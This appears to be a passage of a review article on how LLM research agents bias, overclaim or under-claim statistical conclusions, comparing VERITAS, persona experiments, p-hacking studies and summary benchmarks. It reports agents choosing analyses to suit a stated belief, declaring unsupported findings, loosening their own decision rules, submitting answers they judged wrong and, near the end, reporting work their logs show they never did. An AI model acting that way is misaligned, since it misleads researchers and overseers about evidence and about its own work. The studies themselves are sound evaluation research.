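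Belief influenced the reports in two stages. In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs obtained nearly identical average results on all four questions. The averages then diverged as each side explored different models. The final choice widened the gap further, because agents usually chose a model that fitted their belief better than the average model from their last round.

The logs record two agents finding almost the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration persona recorded it as a consistent finding. The other attributed it to differences between countries and planned to adjust for them. That adjustment is reasonable, and statistical models that included it were somewhat less likely to give a positive answer. The bias was in which results each agent accepted and which it kept working on.

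Some choices did reliably favour one side. Statistical models that used the number of immigrants already living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the flow of new arrivals were more likely to give positive ones. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Across all the choices Miao and colleagues recorded, agents on each side tended to favour the options that suited their belief (rank correlation 0.72).

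Reviewers passed most of the final reports. An AI reviewer, using a different language model from the analysts, passed 137 of 160 (86%), with no significant difference between reports from analysts with opposing beliefs. Human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and 31 (78%) passed by majority. All the reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, covering its variables, sample, statistical model and standard errors, but not the other 99 models.

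These pass rates support the claim that reviewers cannot detect the bias from a report alone, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. Another agent had already repaired the statistical inference in reports that needed it, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%). Miao and colleagues call this moderate agreement, based on a statistic designed for cases where most items pass. But if the AI reviewer passed about 86% of those 40 reports, as it did overall, it and the human majority would agree about 70% of the time even if each had passed the same number of reports at random. The AI and the human experts may therefore not have objected to the same reports.

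### Is a stated belief enough?

Miao and colleagues say that belief alone is enough to make agents diverge, while Bertran and colleagues found that it has little effect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) report a third result on the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*.

In one study, researchers mainly wanted to know whether coding agents would homogenise research by all analysing data in the same way. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each and compared the results with human teams' results. Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, while a sample of 20 human teams averaged 16. None of the agents' models exactly matched a human team's model. Codex's models resembled one another more than the human teams' models did, but neither agent settled on a single standard analysis, and the agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human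 ones.

The researchers then told the agents of their own belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents changed some of their methods, but each agent's average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex did so in four, up from three.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the belief did not shift the verdicts, which is too strong a claim for 20 runs per condition. Claude Code's support rose from 10% to 25%, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. The study did not find an effect, but it did not rule out a large one.

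The three experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Bertran and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | Plausible and implausible | Opposed positions | Anti-immigration and none |
| Search | One self-directed analysis | Ten rounds of ten models | A plan written before any analysis |
| Estimand | Fixed | Free, then fixed as a check | Partly free |
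| Main outcome | Share of runs declaring support | The one model the agent chose | Average of all estimates, and the verdict |
| Effect of belief | Modest | Large | None detected |

The freedom to choose the estimand may explain part of the gap between agents with opposed beliefs, but it cannot explain all of it. A gap remained when Miao and colleagues made all agents on the immigration question estimate the same quantity. The gap also appeared when they replaced Claude Code with Codex, so it does not depend on one company's agent, although the three studies used different versions of the models.

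The length of the search is a more likely explanation. After one round, the agents in Miao and colleagues' experiment had hardly diverged, which fits what Bertran and colleagues found with a single analysis. A belief seems to affect the conclusion only when the agent has repeated opportunities to accept or question results and to choose from a pool of models. Alizadeh and colleagues limited these opportunities by requiring a plan in advance and forbidding the agents to tune results. They also averaged over all estimates, which would hide any bias in which estimate an agent chose to emphasise.

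The prompts in the ten-round experiment also contained more than a belief. The opposed personas included an instruction to trust one's own judgement about which findings were credible, and the instructions for every round began with a reminder to recall one's perspective. A single remark from a user might have less effect. Comparing two opposed beliefs will also tend to show a larger difference than comparing one belief with none.

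Evidence from human analysts is similarly mixed. Bertran and colleagues point out that analysts' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results in two large projects, one of which was the immigration project. The gap of 0.028 comes from a later reanalysis of that project by George Borjas and Nate Breznau. An experiment that varied the number of rounds and the number of reminders separately, with everything else fixed, could settle the question for agents.

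### A new verdict from similar estimates

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested an instruction to favour results that agreed with the hypothesis. With this instruction, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. The estimates changed far less. The average share that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most estimates still gave no clear evidence of an effect, so the change in conclusions came mainly from how the agent interpreted its estimates.

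Codex barely changed, going from three supporting verdicts to five. The same request can therefore affect two agents very differently, so a test of one is weak evidence of how the other will respond.

Alizadeh and colleagues' explanation is that Claude Code left out its decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under the instruction to favour the hypothesis, only eight did, and Claude Code declared support in at least ten of the other 12 runs.

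This explanation is incomplete, because a written rule did not in itself prevent verdicts of support. If ten to 12 of the 18 supporting verdicts came from runs without a rule, the other six to eight came from the eight runs that had one. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. The content of the rules may matter more than their presence, since rules that required a set number of significant outcomes fell from six runs to two. In three runs, the agent loosened or stretched its criterion. It would have less room to do this if the user set the rule and code applied it to the estimates.

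According to Balani and Panda, a February 2026 working paper by Samuel Asher and colleagues found that two coding agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results. Some indirect requests did lead the agents to search for significance, and the estimates grew most in studies whose designs left the most choices open. An agent's refusal of an explicit request is therefore weak evidence that it will resist the same request in another form.

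### Each report can be sound while the choice between them is not

The two kinds of bias need different checks. When Claude Code declared support although most of its estimates were not significant, its verdict was stronger than its own statistics justified. A fixed rule like the one in VERITAS can catch that, if it also includes a way to combine many estimates.

Such a rule cannot detect a biased choice of analysis, because the overclaim rate does not count a YES that an agent reached by searching through analyses. When there is no effect, the chance of a false SUPPORTED is about 12% with five independent tests and 92% with 100. Models fitted to the same data are not independent, so the real figures are lower, but they still rise with the number of attempts.

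The rule can miss the opposite error in the same way. An agent that doubts the hypothesis can choose an analysis with a non-significant result and high power, and the rule will label the hypothesis REFUTED. Two agents could then give opposite verdicts on the same data, and the overclaim rate would still be zero.

An evaluation should therefore measure the process that chose the report. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which shows where a reported result falls among the results that other acceptable analyses would give. Two simpler tests are to run the pipeline on shuffled data and count its claims, and to give it opposing beliefs and measure how far its conclusions move. At about $1.68 per agent, the second test would cost about $67 with 20 agents on each side of a question. Both tests require access to the pipeline, because a finished report does not include the analyses that the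 agent discarded or the prompt that steered it. For this reason, Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

Specifying the analysis in advance also leaves agents less room for choice. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the referee study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result, even though the agents could deviate from the method where they saw good reason. This test used only one specification, and others may leave more choices open.

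A preregistered plan is less of a safeguard if its author has already tried it out. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model on the data, revise the analysis and run it again. A researcher could do this before registering a plan, and the registration would not show it. The paper proposes registering the analysis for the next model, which nobody has been able to try yet.

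## What do the model, repeated attempts, critics and sampling settings change?

Developers also choose settings that hint at no particular answer: which model does the work, how often it can revise its analysis, whether a critic reviews it, and how random its output is. Stoffl and colleagues varied all of these in VERITAS. Their clearest comparison is between four simpler set-ups, each using a single model:

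1. The model gets a table of measurements for each patient and writes one script.
2. The model gets the raw data and writes one script that takes the measurements and runs the test.
3. The model works in a loop of up to three rounds, seeing the output of its code and revising it.
4. The model works in phases, following the same instructions for planning, coding and interpretation as the VERITAS agents.

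The table gives the overclaim and false-refutation rates for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, and for GPT-5.2:

| | Overclaims, open-weight | False refutations, open-weight | Overclaims, GPT-5.2 | False refutations, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One script, prepared table | 44.7% | 7.4% | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| One script, raw data | 65.1% | 6.7% | 45.4% | 8.6% |
| Loop | 25.6% | 10.2% | 14.8% | 11.7% |
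| Phases | 3.8% | 8.5% | 13.0% | 7.9% |

The open-weight model's overclaim rate was 61 percentage points lower in the phased set-up than with the raw-data script, while its false-refutation rate was only 2 points higher. GPT-5.2's overclaim rate was 32 points lower, and its false-refutation rate was also slightly lower. Judging by these two rates alone, the reduction in overclaims had almost no downside.

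The 3.8% is also lower than the open-weight VERITAS team's overclaim rate of 7.2%, which contradicts a statement in the paper that this team had the lowest rate.

Overclaims rose between the first two set-ups because the statistics got worse; the verdicts changed little. Without the prepared table, the open-weight model's share of correct evidence labels fell from 58.1% to 39.0%, but its verdict accuracy stayed at about 63%.

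The reason the loop helped is less clear. Stoffl and colleagues gave the looped and phased set-ups a separate step in which the model interprets its results before giving a verdict. They don't describe such a step for the one-script set-ups, where the model may have committed to an answer before seeing a p-value. YES verdicts with a non-significant or missing p-value fell from 8.7% to 1.5% with the open-weight model, and from 11.0% to zero with GPT-5.2. So the improvement may come largely from reading the results, and less from revising the code. The phased set-up's instructions also contain most of the labelling rule, which probably explains some of its further improvement.

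### Under-claims that the false-refutation rate misses

The false-refutation rate doesn't register a model that answers INCONCLUSIVE too often. Verdict accuracy does, and it moved in opposite directions on the two datasets:

| | Cardiac, open-weight | Brain tumour, open-weight | Cardiac, GPT-5.2 | Brain tumour, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One script, prepared table | 72.7% | 55.2% | 84.1% | 57.7% |
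| One script, raw data | 67.9% | 58.5% | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Loop | 87.5% | 38.5% | 96.6% | 53.9% |
| Phases | 90.7% | 26.2% | 96.9% | 35.1% |

The loop and the phases gave more accurate verdicts on the cardiac hypotheses, which are mostly simple comparisons. Accuracy fell sharply on the brain tumour hypotheses, which often need survival analysis or regression.

More than half of the testable brain tumour hypotheses have the reference label SUPPORTED, so a system that always answered YES would do about as well as the raw-data scripts. The phased open-weight model gave the right verdict 26.2% of the time. Even if all of its correct verdicts were YES, it accepted at most half of the supported hypotheses. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2 accepted at most two thirds.

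The phased set-up under-claimed a lot on the harder hypotheses. Many of these verdicts may have been reasonable given the results the model had, since the set-up's brain tumour analyses led to the right label in only 19.0% of cases with the open-weight model and 32.3% with GPT-5.2. A model should not claim a finding when its analysis has failed, but the user still misses a real effect.

Stoffl and colleagues describe hard-coded p-values as a side effect of the loop and phases. The share of scripts flagged for this rose from 1.4% with the raw-data script to 17.2% with phases for the open-weight model, and from 2.7% to 10.9% for GPT-5.2. But the flag only means that a script contains the 0.05 threshold, so the increase may be harmless. Incomplete reporting is a more serious side effect. The share of runs that reported the test, group sizes, effect size and p-value fell from 82.3% to 57.7% with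 the open-weight model and from 81.2% to 68.1% with GPT-5.2.

Replacing the single phased model with the full VERITAS team raised both error rates, to 7.2% and 24.2% with open-weight models and to 20.0% and 12.6% with GPT-5.2. But it also raised verdict accuracy on the brain tumour hypotheses, to 49.0% with open-weight models and 83.2% with GPT-5.2. Choosing the phased model for its lower error rates would therefore mean losing many correct findings.

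### Running the analysis again

Running the whole pipeline ten times per hypothesis and taking the most common answer improved label accuracy in eight of the ten set-ups that write code, by up to 8 points. It improved verdict accuracy in only four. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but can't help when most runs make the same mistake.

A single run can be very unreliable when the analysis is complicated. Stoffl and colleagues tested the hypothesis about MGMT methylation and survival 100 times with the open-weight team. Only 68 runs finished. The correct verdict, YES, was the most common, but only 26 runs gave it. The median p-value was 0.050, and the middle half of the p-values ranged from 0.034 to 0.70.

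Repeated attempts can also create false findings if the agent sees each result and picks which one to report. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, using real databases such as Amazon reviews. They assigned an invented treatment at random, so its true effect was zero. Eleven models each had ten rounds to improve an analysis by changing which facts about people's past behaviour it adjusted for. After each round, the model saw the estimated effect and its 95% confidence interval.

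If the intervals are valid, 5% should exclude zero. When the models chose which analysis to report, 11.1% of the intervals excluded zero, compared with 7.5% for their first analyses. These models had no stated belief to defend, unlike the agents with personas in the previous section.

He and colleagues propose a rule called Lock Before Reveal. It divides the participants into batches, and the model must fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. Those outcomes can guide only the analysis of later batches. With this rule, 6.8% of the intervals excluded zero, which is above 5% but no worse than with the first analyses.

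The rule doesn't seem to make real effects harder to find. Its intervals were 13–17% narrower on average than those from an analysis with no adjustment. A 15% reduction is equivalent to having 38% more participants, and would raise the chance of detecting an effect from 50% to about 64%. He and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard of searching on some of the data and estimating the effect on the rest. Intervals from locking were 17–19% narrower than those from this safeguard, because locking uses every participant in the estimate.

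The VERITAS overclaim rate would not count these false positives, so a loop can lower that rate while producing more false findings. The risk of false findings depends largely on whether the agent revises its code because it crashed or because the result was disappointing. Self-refinement raised the false discovery rate in *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, which is another reason not to assume that more rounds make claims safer.

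### Changing one part of VERITAS at a time

Stoffl and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component of a system. All of them used the open-weight team:

| Change | Correct labels | Correct verdicts | Correct labels, brain tumour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 63.4% | 71.4% | 36.7% |
| No critic | 60.8% | 73.2% | 32.0% |
| Critic in every phase | 53.2% | 66.5% | 26.0% |
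| Half the context length | 59.7% | 72.0% | 29.0% |
| Double the context length | 60.3% | 72.7% | 31.7% |
| Temperature of zero | 58.5% | 72.6% | 27.7% |
| Higher temperatures, set by role | 61.4% | 70.4% | 32.3% |
| Smallest model (8B) in every role | 19.0% | 65.9% | 4.7% |
| General-purpose model for coding | 59.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Different image model | 56.6% | 70.6% | 22.3% |
| Expert outlines of hearts and tumours | 46.9% | 77.2% | 13.0% |

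By default, the critic reviews only the segmentation and statistics stages. Extending it to planning and interpretation lowered label accuracy by 10.2 points and verdict accuracy by 4.9. Stoffl and colleagues read the records of these runs and found that the critic raised spurious doubts about feasibility and pushed for tests that adjust for other variables where a simple comparison would do. The extra discussion also gave the coding agent more text to process, and its code got worse.

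The adjusted tests could produce false refutations, as adjusting for tumour grade did in the IDH example. But some of the lost accuracy may come from the scoring. The benchmark checks for a particular type of test, so a defensible alternative can count as a mismatch.

Context length is how much text a model can take in at once, and temperature controls how randomly it chooses each word. Changing either made little difference on the cardiac hypotheses, where label accuracy stayed between 90% and 92%. On the brain tumour hypotheses, setting the temperature to zero lowered label accuracy by 9 points. Stoffl and colleagues suggest that complicated analyses benefit from some variety in the code the model tries.

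This explanation may be right, but the last column shows that all ten changes lowered label accuracy on the brain tumour data, which is odd because they include both shorter and longer context and both lower and higher temperatures. Even expert outlines, which should give better measurements than the image model's, cut it by nearly two thirds. Stoffl and colleagues mention that the different data format may have caused minor problems on the cardiac data. The default settings may also have been tuned to this benchmark or had a lucky set of runs. Even if all 590 runs per configuration were independent, differences of about 5 points in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

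Model size had a much clearer effect. With 8-billion-parameter models in every role, label accuracy fell by 44.4 points and verdict accuracy by only 5.5. The small models often gave the right answer but seldom produced the statistics to support it.

Using a general-purpose model for coding instead of a specialised one raised verdict accuracy by 8.6 points. Stoffl and colleagues suggest this is because the general-purpose model writes simpler code that finishes more often. That can't be the whole explanation, since verdict accuracy excludes runs that didn't finish.

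Stoffl and colleagues report only accuracy for these ablations, not overclaim or false-refutation rates, so the results can't show which error changed. The general-purpose coding model may have increased the number of true hypotheses accepted or false ones rejected. Label accuracy fell while verdict accuracy rose, so the model may even have raised the overclaim rate. Judging by the problems in the records, the extra critic probably caused more under-claims.

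### Critics can make a system more lenient

Some experiments in neighbouring fields report errors separately. *AstroReview* (2025) describes a system that judges proposals for telescope time. Its strongest configuration combined several reviewers, a meta-reviewer that merges their reports, and a reliability check. It recognised more of the good proposals but only 46% of the bad ones, worse than guessing. The bad proposals were synthetic and still had features that appeal to reviewers, so results on real rejected proposals might differ. Extra reviewers seem to have made this system more lenient, whereas the extra critic in VERITAS probably made that system too cautious.

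The kind of check may matter more than the number of critics. *FactReview* (2026) tests a system that verifies claims in research papers. Removing the system's check of the experimental design raised the rate of false support from 6.8% to 12.7%. In the full system, a program applies fixed rules to decide each claim's status. When a language model applied the same rules instead, false support rose to 12.4%, and the system found 71.3% of known problems, down from 76.4%. Neither measure counts sound claims that the system wrongly rejects, so the program's advantage could come partly from being stricter.

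A change in set-up can also affect similar models differently. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers looked for errors in scientific papers, including clean copies with no planted errors. On clean astrophysics papers, a more structured prompt lowered the share of GPT-5.5's flags that were false from 8.7% to 3.4%, but raised Claude's from 1.0% to 5.2%. On machine-learning papers, the structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

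Requiring agents to check their work makes them check more, but it's unclear whether this improves their conclusions. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) compared eight agents that had to pass checks with eight that did not. All eight agents with required checks recalculated their main results from saved data, but only one of the others did. The paper did not find that the checks made conclusions more valid, but fifteen of the sixteen agents had named the same material, so the experiment could hardly have detected an improvement. The agents without required checks explored somewhat more, including trying to disprove their own claims, though this difference could be due to chance.

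### Does the model matter more than the set-up?

The largest study of this question, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the VERITAS results. It covers more than 25,000 runs on tasks in eight scientific areas, from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions. The researchers combined three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) with two scaffolds (software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results). They attribute 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold.

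The 41.4% is the share due to reasoning ability alone, which Ríos-García and colleagues measured with separate test questions. In the appendix, knowledge and reasoning together account for 45.2%. They also tried seven other versions of the statistical model, and the base model's share ranged from 31% to 46%. The scaffold's share was always tiny.

But shares of variation depend on which options a study compares. Both scaffolds in this study are simple loops that show the model the result of each action, and they differ mainly in how the model writes its requests. The study doesn't test anything like the step from one script to a loop, and it leaves out systems with separate planning stages, debates or specialist agents. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of limitations, yet they write in the abstract that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" the failures,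 which is a more general claim than their evidence supports.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Ríos-García and colleagues predicted whether a task succeeded, which is closer to accuracy than to overclaiming. A simple breakdown of the variation among the eight single-model results in VERITAS shows how much this matters:

| Outcome | Due to the model | Due to the set-up | Due to the combination |
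|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Overclaim rate | 4% | 88% | 8% |
| False-refutation rate | 26% | 38% | 36% |

In VERITAS too, the model mattered more than the set-up for accuracy, but the set-up mattered far more for overclaims. The exact shares mean little because they come from only two models and four set-ups, but they show that the two studies can both be right.

Better software could probably also reduce some of the differences that Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to the model. GPT-OSS-120B produced incorrectly formatted output in 41% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers deliberately did not add retries or other ways to correct these errors.

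Their other main finding is that agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that this is the share of 619 annotated runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the runs and agreed closely with human experts on a sample of 25.

Ignoring evidence can lead a model to overclaim or under-claim. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule and noticed that its proposed answer predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It concluded that the answer was wrong but submitted it anyway. In another run, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidates that included the right molecule but never used the list.

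But the ignored result may often not have mattered. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine tasks such as running simulations (82% of runs) and least often in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). Yet they succeeded more often at the routine tasks, so the 68% is a poor measure of how often their conclusions were wrong.

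## Does the written text claim more or less than the results?

A pipeline's last product is text, and text can misstate a result even when the analysis is sound and every number is correct. Suppose a study compares 130 nurses aged 40 to 60 who walk to work with 130 who drive. The walkers' resting heart rate is 3 beats per minute (bpm) lower on average, with a 95% interval from 1 to 5. A writer could report this at three strengths:

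| Strength | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the result | It remains unclear whether heart rate differed between nurses who walked to work and nurses who drove. |
| Equal to the result | Among 260 nurses aged 40 to 60, those who walked to work had a resting heart rate 3 bpm lower, on average, than those who drove (95% interval 1 to 5). |
| Stronger than the result | Walking to work lowers resting heart rate by 3 bpm, so people who drive should consider walking. |

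The strongest version drops the qualifiers, so a finding about middle-aged nurses becomes one about everybody. It changes the past tense to the present, which makes an observation read as a general fact. It also presents a correlation as a cause, although healthier nurses may be more likely to walk, and turns the finding into advice. The number stays the same, and a rule that compares the verdict with the statistics would pass the sentence, because the p-value is about 0.003 and the direction is right.

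### Summaries of published research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Two coders marked a text as "generalised" if its results contained at least one of three features:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective")
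- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation

They marked all other texts as "restricted". A model overgeneralised when the original was restricted and its summary was generalised.

The coders had no separate category for causal wording, but it often appeared alongside the changes they did count. One abstract reported that, among women with a history of gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk. The coders counted this as a change of tense, though the change from association to cause matters more.

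The three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. These are net figures: the number of medical abstracts that a model broadened, minus the number it narrowed. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion to begin with, so each model had 80 chances to broaden and only 20 to narrow. With a simple request for a summary, the results were:

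| | Broadened, out of 80 | Narrowed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as likely to narrow a broad conclusion as to broaden a narrow one, although 20 abstracts are too few to be sure. Peters and Chin-Yee focus on overgeneralisation because it was far more frequent. It was more frequent partly because most of the medical abstracts had narrow conclusions to begin with.

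They also compared three models with experts who had summarised the same 100 articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). This doesn't mean that such conclusions were five times as common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that about 68% of the models' summaries did. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate, so they might compare less well with the models than these experts did.

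Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made generalised summaries more likely overall, with an odds ratio of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may resemble how people told not to think of something can't help thinking of it, but nobody has tested that idea. It may also matter that the instruction doesn't mention scope, since a broad statement can seem accurate.

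Setting the temperature to zero rather than 0.7 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, which would lower a rate of 70% to about 36%. In VERITAS, a temperature of zero seemed to worsen the more difficult analyses, so a pipeline might use that setting only for the writing.

All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and their rates say little about current ones.

### A broader sentence need not be false

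Researchers run trials to learn something general, so a general sentence is often justified. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary kept the population but said "is associated with". The change of tense is coded as an overgeneralisation, but it would hardly mislead anyone.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalisations are warranted, but they did not check whether the ones in the summaries were. They judged the summaries by fidelity to the source, on the view that someone who asks for a summary should get the claims in the original text. Their rates therefore measure how often summaries depart from the source, not how often they make false statements.

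Some departures are clearly harmful, though. One trial's conclusion was that weekly dulaglutide, at two specified doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", although the trial's conclusion did not mention safety. The fidelity standard also misses overclaims in the abstract itself, because a summary that repeats them faithfully will pass.

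### Scoring claims against the evidence behind them

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* checks whether the evidence justifies the conclusions in long reports that agents using 2026 models write after searching the web. To compute its measure, SmoothScore, a model first extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for limits, conditions and counter-evidence. The system groups the findings by topic, and a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the wording is materially stronger or broader than the evidence.

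The results on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions, were:

| | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

The Claude models stayed closest to the originals in the 2025 study of summaries, but here they smoothed about twice as often as the GPT-5.6 models. The tasks differ a lot, so how a model writes summaries may not predict how it writes a research report.

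Some claims combined findings that nobody had tested together. In one report, the agent wrote that three techniques for reducing a model's running costs would together keep very large models fast, but the cited studies had tested each technique separately. Other claims extended a result beyond its original conditions, or used conclusive language such as "fundamentally resolves". The agent seemed more likely to overclaim when asked which of two approaches was more promising, because it dropped qualifications to justify its choice.

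The agents had also read very little of what they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying otherwise on search results. The researchers therefore had both models write the reports again, with the full documents, with instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or with both. The table gives the share of claims scoring 3 or more:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
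|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

An instruction to be careful seems to help most when the model has the evidence it needs to follow it.

It is harder to tell whether the new reports claim too little. One original report recommended protecting old knowledge softly instead of permanently freezing parts of the network. The judge gave this a 4 because some of the cited studies had frozen parts successfully. The new version listed both methods as options and scored 1. It is more faithful, but it no longer recommends either method, and the score doesn't measure whether the evidence justified preferring one.

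*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to 872 papers from two machine-learning conferences. A panel of eight models extracted 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions, matched them with evidence in the body of each paper, and scored their overstatement from 0 to 1. The models scored each claim from the paper alone and again after reading each reviewer's comments. Reading the comments raised the average score by only 0.028.

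The researchers then trained smaller models to predict the panel's scores. The best one reached an agreement of 0.58, where 1 means identical scores, compared with 0.49 for the best models without this training. These figures measure how well a model can imitate the panel, not how well it would agree with experts.

In a case study, James and colleagues kept the evidence fixed and changed only the wording. The evidence came from experiments on how a model's numerical representations of sentences move during training:

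| Wording, in brief | Overstatement |
|---|---|
| The observations suggest that movement toward the origin is one of several processes | 0.1 |
| The representations move toward the origin, and more areas become well defined | 0.2 |
| The movement is consistent and clarifies under-represented regions | 0.6 |
| The paper formally proves that the representations converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The score clearly changes with wording, and the 0.85 for "proof" is justified because the paper contains experiments and no proof. But the most hedged sentence also gets the best score, so an author using the tool to revise a paper could keep improving the score by saying less.

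### A benchmark that counts omissions

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, penalise a text for omissions as well as errors. Their benchmark, SciConBench, launched with about 9,110 questions and had grown to 9,214 by October 2026. Each question comes from a Cochrane review, a systematic review of the medical evidence on one topic. An agent searches the web and writes a paragraph-length conclusion. Software blocks its access to the review and anything published after it.

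A model then breaks the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts, and a judge model compares them:

precision = (share of the agent's facts that the review supports) × (1 − share that the review contradicts)

recall = share of the reviewers' concluding facts that the agent's text supports

Suppose an agent states ten facts, of which the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three. Its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it covers four of the reviewers' eight facts, its recall is 0.5. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.54 × 0.5 / (0.54 + 0.5) = 0.52. It is high only if both precision and recall are high.

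In the main test, on 268 recent reviews, the best system had an F1 of 0.337:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | 0.467 | 0.298 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.350 | 0.329 | 0.297 |

(F1 is averaged over questions, so it can't be calculated from the other two columns.) A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, so the scoring accounts for little of the gap. The SciConBench dashboard repeats the test monthly with the latest models and newly published reviews.

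GPT-5.1 covered more of the reviewers' facts than o3-deep-research did, but the reviews supported a smaller share of the facts it stated. Longer conclusions also generally had higher recall and lower precision, and their F1 was no better.

However, low precision and low recall don't correspond exactly to overclaiming and under-claiming. Even a true fact lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it. An overclaim can also lower recall. If the reviewers concluded that the evidence is very uncertain and the agent writes that the treatment works, the agent has missed one of their facts. An agent that turns a firm finding into a "may" can lower both measures. Both kinds of error can therefore reduce SciConBench scores, but someone has to read the errors to tell them apart.

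Jung and colleagues read 20 logs and found that in 18 of them the agent had failed when putting the evidence together, for instance by overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence or inventing an effect size. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

### Agents describing their own work

An agent's report can also misstate what the agent did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses "overclaiming" to mean that an agent's final response reports work that its own log shows it did not do. The term applies regardless of the quality of the work.

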